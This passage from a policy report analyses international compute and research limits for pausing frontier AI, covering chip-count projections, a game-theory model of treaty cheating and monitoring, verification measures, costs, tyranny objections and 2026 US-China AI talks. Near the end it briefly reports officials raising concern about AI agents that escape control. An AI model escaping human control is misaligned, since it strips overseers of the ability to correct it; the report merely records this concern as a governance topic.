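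Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If so, the loop is weaker still. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the current value to be rising.

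Other evidence from 2026 also suggests an upward trend. Anthropic compared its models' decisions on AI research problems with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April, up from half the time for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Nearly all of these numbers come from AI companies or from people's impressions of their own work, so they are better evidence of a trend than of its size.

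Supporters of compute limits could also cite the OpenAI figure, because it shows that AI agents doing research use compute. Under a cap on research compute, a lab could run more of these agents only by running fewer experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect short bursts of rapid growth. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making training software run faster. But if a program already runs at half its theoretical best speed, even a perfect researcher can only double its speed. A chip freeze might therefore begin with a burst of improvement that soon runs out. Governments that judged the freeze by its first year could wrongly conclude that limits on compute don't work.

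### Data and training environments

Much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because it covers all gains that more compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most of these gains.

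Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the compute needed to reach a given score about 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, and that newer recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not show.

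If this is even partly right, compute limits do little to slow one large source of progress. Patel and Han's biggest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a thousand times less than the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval. Gains from better filtering will still run out, because most of Patel and Han's text collections are selected from the same archive of web pages. Other kinds of data differ in how much compute they need.

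| Kind of data | What it takes to produce | Effect of a cap on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | Small test runs and a program that scores pages | Slight |
| Records of how people use chatbots | Serving customers | None |
| Examples written by experts | Paid human labour | None |
| Training environments | Programmers, with growing help from AI | Slight, until a developer trains on them |
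| Text generated by AI models | Large amounts of computing | Strong, if regulators count it as research |

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for AI developers, for example to teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. These companies need programmers more than chips, so a pause would affect them mainly if developers stopped paying for environments they were not yet allowed to use.

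None of the proposals described so far would stop companies from building environments or hiring experts to write examples. MIRI's treaty and felipecalerof's cap would restrict only some ways of choosing or generating data. A direct limit on environments would be hard to enforce, because a simulated spreadsheet looks much like ordinary software.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Slow collection makes the overhang from a pause worse, because developers could use the pause to gather data that a company racing ahead would not have had time to collect. The size of this part of the overhang is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues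 found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be a randomised trial inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams different amounts of staff and experiment compute and comparing what they discover. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials. Such trials would be expensive, though using AI agents instead of human teams would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

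The competing views predict different results for a team that loses half its experiment compute. On the AI Futures Project's figures, its research effort would fall by about a quarter. It would fall by half if compute is the only input and research slows in proportion to it, and by very little if the critics are right. A useful trial would also have to test the teams' discoveries in large models, because some methods show little benefit in small ones, and last long enough for the easy ideas to run out.

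American export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips, which provides a rougher test. Peter Barnett's results suggest that China's algorithms should still improve at about the normal rate. Slower improvement would be evidence that limiting compute also slows research. The comparison with a worldwide freeze is imperfect because Chinese companies can read published American research, which developers in a freeze could not rely on as much.

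The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much each new model raises research effort. If careful measurements show an increase of more than 15% for each point on Epoch AI's index, a hardware freeze alone would not stop software progress from accelerating. AI companies already hold most of the records needed to measure this, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to agents.

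## How long partial limits hold as chips and algorithms improve

Some research continues even under strict limits on computing, and each better method reduces the number of chips a forbidden system needs. Governments may therefore be able to enforce a limit in its first year but not in its tenth.

### Fewer chips every year

Suppose a company could train a forbidden system today with 1,000 chips running for a few months. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same job takes about 333 chips after one year, 37 after three years and one or two after six. If the performance of each chip also rises 1.6-fold a year, as Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems, about nine of the newest chips are enough after three years, and one is enough before the end of the fifth year.

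Slower research delays this a great deal. The table counts today's chips and uses the three assumptions about research under a frozen chip stock.

| Research during the limits | After three years | After six years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods still improve threefold a year | 37 | 1 or 2 | less than 1 |
| Growth in research effort falls to 30% of normal | 150 | 46 | 11 |
| Experiment compute is the only input | 230 | 130 | 83 |

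The starting figure is an example, because nobody knows how many chips a dangerous system would need. But a wrong guess here matters less than a wrong guess about research. If the true number is 10,000, the requirement falls to each figure in the first row about two years later. The figures in the first row probably also fall too fast towards the end, since many methods save much less compute in small runs than in large ones.

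Enforcement depends on how soon a project could fit into a site that inspectors would miss. At the threefold rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years, and intelligence agencies could probably still find a site of that size. A project that needs 1,000 chips today would reach the 16-H100 threshold in MIRI's draft treaty in under four years.

Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason Plan A can't last indefinitely. Once a university's hardware can train a dangerous system, any country might be hiding a few small supercomputers capable of this, so rivals who distrust each other can no longer rely on an agreement. The post predicts that this will become pressing within a few decades. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, it would happen much sooner.

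### Less time to respond to cheating

Growth in computing makes cheating quicker long before a handful of chips is enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The follower progresses through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so if the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

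If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a follower that secretly resumes after a year does research twice as fast as it could have at the start of the pause. It catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12, or in 5.7 months if it resumes after two years. The leader has that long to notice and restart its own programme.

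Whether the agreement survives then depends on how tempting it is to cheat and how much it costs to catch a cheat. Gan gives each country the following payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it resumes in secret and the other side doesn't notice in time
- 1.0 if both race, which is also what a cheat gets if the other side notices in time
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other side advances.

With these numbers, cheating pays only if the chance of escaping notice is above 68%, which is (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0). Monitoring must therefore have at least a 32% chance of exposing the cheat within the response window, the time the other side has to act. Findings arrive at random in the model, so the average number needed per month is

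monitoring needed = 0.383 / response window in months

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Each unit of monitoring costs each country 27, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The most they will pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month, which is enough only while the window is at least 6.9 months.

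| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to draw level | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation lasts until month 18.9. By month 24 each country would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. From then on, too little of the example's 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can't begin. Slow reactions also shorten the agreement. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart, and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

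These inputs are illustrative. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values a country places on survival and strategic control, and that the dates don't estimate how long a real treaty would last. The conclusion that the limits eventually stop holding is more robust, because it requires only that compute keeps growing while the payoffs and the cost of monitoring stay the same.

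The results depend most on the assumed chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The payoffs use 40%, but the paper's own simulation of AI development gives 80%. A leader that believed the higher number would rather keep waiting than join a race, so the other country could cheat without fear of a response, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after about six months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

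Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. Those two countries could never reach an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost.

Deterrence in this model also leaves a lot of risk. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that did cheat would succeed 68% of the time. By the same formula, cheating would succeed about half the time even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring at the outset. Those odds may be acceptable to a government worried about its rival's position, since a rational rival wouldn't try to cheat. MIRI would want much better odds because it fears a superintelligence built by anyone.

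More fundamentally, overtaking a paused rival may not be worth much. In the simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower cheats loses its lead, but still reaches the highest capability level first after it restarts. Cheating is worthwhile only if a country can do something decisive with a temporary lead, an assumption Gan acknowledges in the model.

### What a cap on chips adds

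The same equations provide the strongest argument for adding chip limits to a training pause. In them, the date at which a country cheats matters only because compute has grown since the pause began. If compute stops growing, a follower that cheats in the third year takes as long to catch up as one that cheats in the first week. Setting compute growth to zero in the paper's progress equation, with the other inputs unchanged, gives a catch-up time of about 15 months at every date. This is more than 12 months because the follower's compute no longer grows while it catches up. The catch-up time never falls to 6.9 months, so monitoring that deters cheating at the start still deters it years later.

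The freeze has to come early, because if governments let compute grow for two years first, the follower would need about 6.6 months, which is already too short in the example.

Slower growth also helps. For two countries with equal capability and compute, where a cheat wins by opening a 12-month lead, Gan gives the last month at which cooperation holds as

last month = (1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

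γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed at a fixed level of capability, which is half the growth rate of compute. If compute quadruples each year, as the paper assumes, the answer is month 12.4.

That growth rate is on the high side. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, projected 2.25-fold a year. The model also leaves out the possibility that a pause might discourage companies from buying chips.

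A more serious gap is that Gan assumes the countries stop all capability research, so nobody finds better methods during the pause. If research continues somewhere, a cheater can use the results. The table applies the formula to each case, with the simplification that better methods count as extra compute.

| What grows during the pause | Combined growth per year | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|
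| Chips at 4x, methods at 3x | 12x | month 8 |
| Chips at 4x, no better methods (Gan's assumption) | 4x | month 12 |
| Chips at 3.3x, no better methods | 3.3x | month 14 |
| Chips at 2.25x, no better methods | 2.25x | month 19 |
| Frozen chip stock, methods at 3x | 3x | month 15 |
| Frozen chip stock, methods at 1.7x | 1.7x | month 28 |
| Frozen chip stock, no better methods | none | no limit |

Freezing the chip stock while research continues at full speed extends the agreement from eight months to 15. If the chip shortage also slows research to about half speed, the agreement lasts 28 months. The case for chip limits is therefore strong in this model, but much of their value depends on how far they slow research, or on a separate limit on research that governments can enforce.

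### Hidden chips

In Gan's model, countries can buy as much monitoring as they like at a fixed price. Real inspectors would first have to find the chips. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could locate 98.5% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. Inspectors might fail to trace 1.5% of these, or 3 million, counting all chips worldwide, whoever owns them. The covert project in the story is a single operation with only about 500,000. Plan A separately estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing if it began a year before the deal, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This estimate doesn't allow for the chance that someone later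 discovers the site. The story's 500,000 is 0.25% of the world total, towards the low end of that range. The figure would also fit if the 98.5% of chips that inspectors can trace refers to China's own chips, as Astral Codex Ten puts it in one passage. Then 500,000 would be the untraced 1.5% of a Chinese stock of about 33 million.

The project expects a hidden effort to be slow because it would have so little compute. About half of the 200 million would go to AI research, which is 200 times as much as a hidden effort with 500,000 would have. How much this slows the hidden effort depends on how strongly compute affects research speed. The table shows how long the hidden effort would take to make a year of ordinary progress under three assumptions from the debate about compute and research.

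| Hidden H100-equivalents | Research 2.5x faster with 10x compute | Research speed follows the square root of compute | Research 5x faster with 10x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 8 years | 14 years | 41 years |
| 1.5 million | 5 years | 8 years | 19 years |
| 3 million | 4 years | 6 years | 12 years |

If the world was two years from a dangerous system when the deal began, each figure doubles. So "more than a decade" is a reasonable estimate for 500,000 chips. For the full 1.5%, that estimate holds only if the world was still far from a dangerous system or if research depends heavily on compute. A covert project of this kind would probably also lose compute over time as its chips wore out, unlike the cheat in Gan's model.

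Estimates of chip smuggling give a rough check on these sizes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. A stock as large as the one in the story may therefore already exist outside the normal sales records that inspectors would use to trace chips, though smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from a future inspector. Even 1.6 million would be only 0.8% of the 2029 total, and the chips would be old by then.

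### Objections to the covert-project estimate

Some critics think the estimate puts too much weight on chips. One points out that the brain may do only about 10^15 operations a second, which a single H100 can roughly match, so 1.5 million hidden chips would have at least the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains. On that view, a covert project would mainly lack the right method, and it might rediscover one that everyone else had agreed to ban. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan A holds methods back for this reason. That reply works for methods already found and restricted, but less well if Steve Byrnes is right that a new paradigm could need little computing, since a small group might then find it first.

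Governments may also disagree about what inspectors find. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a launch and each side knows that the other can detect it. A dangerous advance in AI has no such signal, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree, and a rival might suspect that an accusation was a pretext. Such disputes also weaken Gan's result, which assumes that findings are always true and public. If governments need months to agree on what a finding means, the delay uses up the response window just as a slow restart does. In most of the failures that the project imagines, monitoring works but officials explain the warning away.

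The AI Futures Project replies that open research and the threat of destroying each other's data centres would greatly improve the present situation, even without detailed rules for settling disputes. That's a fair defence of having a deal, but it leaves the point about delay unanswered.

The project also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that its estimates remain very uncertain. In its scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of better lie detectors.

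### Checking limits on research

Any limit on chips would give governments much more time if they could also limit research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, examines how governments could check each other's compliance with research limits and lists 28 possible measures. Eight are for finding or preventing covert projects, 12 are for AI companies and other organisations that have declared their work, five are for checking what known chips are doing, and three are for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

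Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which already exist, to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Declared companies could run software that scans their code and alerts inspectors only when it finds a likely violation. Inspectors could also work on site, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Reviewing large training runs for unfamiliar methods would help keep the results of secret research off the biggest computers.

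Partial limits are weakest against small experiments. About half of the methods that Peter Barnett studied took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Many ideas still need larger tests, which inspectors could detect more easily. Some of the legal tools are also untried. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no country has ever done so. Scientists haven't shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so the lie detectors hoped for in Plan A would need technology that nobody has built yet.

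Checks can have a large effect without catching everyone, because most people and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort stayed at 10%, the upper end of his range, the simple research equation used for the table of chip numbers implies that a job needing 1,000 chips today would still need about 750 after three years and 480 after ten. With research at full speed, it would need 37 after three years. So even a ban that many people broke could keep the number of chips needed high for a long time.

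That calculation assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a covert project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any experts, so fewer people could notice or report it. Anyone with a copy of the model could also run many more copies. Scher sees one advantage in this, since governments can monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would raise. But running a model takes few chips, so the monitoring would have to cover nearly every cluster.

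Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research. Governments could introduce some measures quickly, such as interviews and protection for whistleblowers, but checks on what chips are doing still need a lot of development. If those checks are ready only after AI has automated research, verification will be much harder. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about timing. Its scenario begins the deal about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and one of its members says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point.

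## How much control each design would need

The measures that make limits last longer also reach further into business, research and private life. Depending on the design, "global control of computing" can mean anything from a few inspectors in chip factories to police checking home computers. The table compares what seven designs would need at the start to hold for several years.

| Design | States that must join | Firms and sites inspected | Smallest machine covered | What researchers may not do |
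|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | US, China and any other country with frontier developers | AI developers, large cloud companies | About 3,000 H100s | Train above the cap |
| Cap on research compute | US alone for a short slowdown, otherwise every country with a large AI industry | Accounts and data centres of large AI companies | None (the cap covers a company's yearly total) | Exceed the company's yearly budget |
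| Halt to data-centre building | Every country where companies could build instead | Building sites | None that already exists | Nothing |
| Limits on chip supply (Plan A*) | US, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Chip designers, chip factories, equipment makers | One AI chip, as it leaves the factory | Nothing |
| Plan A | US and China, later every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain | Chip factories, chip buyers, data centres, later AI-run industry | One AI chip | Use banned methods, keep methods secret, exceed the ceiling, release new open-weight models |
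| MIRI agreement | US and China, then as many others as possible | Chip factories, all registered clusters, research organisations | Just over 16 H100s | Train above 10^24 FLOP, or study, teach or publish better general training methods |
| Dismantling the supply chain | US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, China | Chip factories and equipment makers (to close them), chip owners | One AI chip | Nothing at first |

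The 3,000 H100 figure is based on a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A smaller cluster would need more than a year to reach that cap, so inspectors could ignore it. One country could halt data-centre building immediately, as Senator Sanders proposes, but companies would then build abroad.

The designs can't be ranked on a single scale from mild to severe, because they differ in both how many governments they need and what they restrict. Limits on chip supply need six governments at the outset, but they would directly affect only a few firms and would affect everyone else mainly through higher prices. MIRI's treaty could begin with two governments, but it is the only design that forbids people to study or teach particular ideas.

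Designs also differ in how much foreign monitoring they would need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting unauthorised training or data centres by the access they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some need rules about the hardware itself. Satellites could do much of the checking for a halt to construction. A cap on training runs needs more access, because a forbidden run looks much like ordinary computing from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could probably verify many agreements without speculative new technology. That helps the case for the milder designs, though countries may still object to inspections that would work.

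### What the 16-chip threshold would mean

MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the power of most consumer PCs. Its exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100s therefore covers the combined power of roughly 50 to 160 such PCs, so no household would exceed the limit by accident.

These rules would affect universities more. AI servers usually hold eight chips, so a laboratory could own two servers and stay exempt. If it bought a third, it would have to register the cluster and move it into a monitored building. Laboratories would often reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP before they exceeded the chip limit. Sixteen H100s reach that threshold in a week, so a doctoral student who wanted to train one language model on all sixteen for ten days would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

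A small firm that only uses AI would lose little, because it could rent computing in a monitored data centre and keep using existing models. A start-up that trains narrow models, such as ones that read medical scans, might need an exception for its larger runs. A start-up whose main asset was a cheaper way to train general-purpose models would have to close or change its business, even if it owned only one server.

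The threshold is set by total computing power, so fewer chips would reach it as chips improved. If performance per chip kept growing 1.6-fold a year, four of the newest chips would reach it after three years and one after six. MIRI's treaty would prevent this by banning work on better chips. A government that copied the threshold without the ban would soon be registering individual chips, even before it lowered the threshold to account for better methods.

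### The tyranny objection

Belrose feared that enforcing a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny, and Barnett feared that only a worldwide police state could sustain one for more than a few decades. The most direct reply is *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A and defends its rules for chips. Under these rules, factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres would publish basic facts about their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either the United States or China would be able to halt the chips remotely.

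Alexander compares this with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit, and pharmacies enter sales in a database. Doctors and patients find the system very annoying, but it hasn't produced a surveillance state. He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer, larger firms make them. He expects the rules to move chipmaking from the middle of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th percentile. He based that figure on three guesses (his own, a chip expert's and an AI model's), which ended up between the 75th and 97th percentiles.

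The comparison with medicine works for chip factories but is a weaker guide to enforcement, because medicine rules can work tolerably well even if some pills reach the black market, whereas one hidden cluster could make a pause fail. Alexander contrasts Xanax with cocaine, where enforcement led to no-knock raids and street searches. As long as a dangerous system needs thousands of $40,000 chips in a building full of power cables, governments can regulate it the way they regulate Xanax factories. If a few ordinary machines were enough, they would need enforcement closer to what they use against cocaine.

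He answers the worry about home computers with Plan A's calculation that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take about 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Plan A would limit consumer hardware only if production were heading for about twice today's level, which he expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments would then either put the devices under a cap-and-trade system or require chips that can't train AI.

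Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised objections that the post doesn't fully answer. One runs a powerful home computer built from old server parts and expects today's AI chips to become cheap enough to use the same way. Plan A would send such chips to licensed data centres, so the promise that nobody will take your laptop wouldn't cover them. MIRI's treaty would let him keep up to 16 of them, though it is much stricter about nearly everything else.

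Another objection is that a chip that "can't train AI" would have to detect what its owner was doing with it, or be bad at a kind of arithmetic that other programs also use, because graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) separates controls on where AI hardware goes from changes to the hardware itself. A sales register mostly burdens the seller, but a restriction built into a chip limits its owner's liberty for as long as the chip works.

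The objection about creeping thresholds is probably the strongest. Wherever governments set the threshold, chipmakers will design the most useful chip that falls just below it, that chip will become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators will have to tighten the threshold. Something similar happened when Nvidia designed its A800 and H800 chips to fit under the American export limits of 2022, and the government tightened the limits a year later. Defenders answer that law is full of arbitrary thresholds that do no great harm, and that training without specialised chips costs far more. That answer works while the cost gap remains large. But governments would restrict consumer devices only once those devices had become powerful enough to matter for training AI, and by then it would be much harder to separate them from specialised chips.

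Astral Codex Ten concedes in its introduction to Plan A that stopping technical progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. Plan A aims to avoid this by finishing within a decade or two. Both the critics and Plan A's defenders expect the necessary control to grow with time, and they disagree mainly about whether a pause can end before the control becomes intolerable. This is a harder problem for MIRI, whose proposed halt might last for decades, although its ban on research is meant to keep thresholds from falling.

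Like surveillance, Plan A's limits on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) could lead to tyranny. Companies would have to stop training new ones after 2030. To compensate, they would have to publish their methods, so that dozens of companies with enough computing could build comparable systems. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and skip the publication rule, which would leave a few companies and officials in charge of the best AI. His list of costs also covers only chip rules. Plan A would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones under similar monitoring, a much larger job than auditing chip factories.

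Other countries have their own reason to worry. A critic in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that it mainly gives the United States and China a well-informed way to use brute force, whereas real agreements limit what powerful countries can do. The same complaint applies to MIRI's two-member Council. A project member responds to fears of surveillance by arguing that the possibilities for it would be worse under the alternatives to Plan A. Alexander similarly argues that an uncontrolled race would probably leave one company, or the government behind it, with most of the power. If that's right, the relevant comparison is between kinds of concentrated power. But this argument depends on forecasts about superintelligence that Barnett, for one, doesn't accept as grounds for delay, and someone who doubts them has no reason to accept a definite sacrifice now.

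### Nuclear materials and export controls

Supporters of chip limits often point out that the world restricts nuclear materials without living under a dictatorship. MIRI's proposal takes the idea of monitored buildings from START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and the use of cameras and sensors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Advanced chips do resemble enriched uranium in that both come from a few large, expensive plants.

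The comparison with nuclear control fails in three places. Enriched uranium has no household use, while AI chips are specialised versions of hardware that billions of people own. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant. For decades the IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the quantity from which someone might make one, but no such number would stay valid for chips. Finally, nuclear control has survived several failures, including North Korea's, while MIRI could not accept even one failure.

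MIRI cites the American doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret", meaning the law restricts it from the moment anyone thinks of it, as a precedent for its limits on research. This precedent is less reassuring than the inspections. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case when others published similar material. Nuclear secrecy also affected a small field that governments largely paid for, whereas AI research is commercial, international and mostly public.

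Governments already regulate chips through export controls. In January 2026, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities as banks do, to vouch for the physical security of their customers' customers, and to have independent laboratories test the chips' performance. Hardly anyone objected, and Alexander concludes that much of what people call dystopian in Plan A is already law.

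He is right about the paperwork. But the January rules were part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China, and they don't limit what anyone trains or bring foreign inspectors into American data centres. China can also get around chip controls. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling up to the end of 2025 was much higher, at about a third of China's AI computing. The two estimates cover different dates, but the gap is large enough to suggest that nobody counts these chips well. Ordinary trade controls are therefore good evidence that governments can regulate chips without tyranny, but they don't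 show that such light regulation would be enough for a pause.

### What the limits would cost

Inspection is cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's monitoring hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year.

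Neither estimate includes the much larger loss from scarce computing. If the world's AI computing would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, freezing the stock for three years would leave everyone with about one thirty-sixth of the computing they would have had. The shortage would affect hospitals, scientists and software companies as well as AI developers, although better methods would let them do more with the same chips. A column in Semafor argues that existing models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, but that this would require more data-centre capacity. On that view, a halt to building would sacrifice the benefits of AI that people could get most safely.

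A cap on research compute avoids most of this loss. IFP, the think tank behind the Chinese computing forecast, proposes something similar called "pacing". If automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, governments would encourage companies to move computing and staff from that research to work such as serving customers and building new applications. Society would still lose whatever cures and inventions the faster research would have brought. Chips would also keep accumulating, so this design would leave the most hardware overhang, although it would affect ordinary users least.

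Plan A tries to combine growth with control by letting computing and robots multiply under a cap on yearly production. In its scenario, the American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 25 times the world's computing at the start of 2029. Demand is still so great that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, predicts that the robot limits would slow economic growth significantly and that permits would probably cost even more. It also expects the limits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. If the scenario's assumptions hold, growth would still be extraordinary by today's standards, so the loss would mostly be the additional growth that the cap prevents.

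Dismantling would cost the most, since a lasting version would also close factories that make phone chips.

### How far governments have moved

The United States, acting alone, has come closest to regulating the world's access to AI computing. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes as the most comprehensive American attempt to use dominance in chips and cloud services for that purpose. The rule was meant to control who got computing, and it would not have paused research in the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

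In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House said the new forum would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

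Even for an incident channel, the US and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on, according to Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

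Bessent said in November that the dialogue now existed. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

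Three days before that meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says companies now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms could rent computing, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but has not imposed any so far, and on 24 November China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals used in making chips. The H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remains the best that China can buy with a licence, although Trump has said he might allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

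These controls are a poor start for a joint limit, because their purpose is to keep America ahead. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If that industry succeeds, America and its allies will lose much of their power over the chip supply, and a worldwide limit will depend even more on China's consent.

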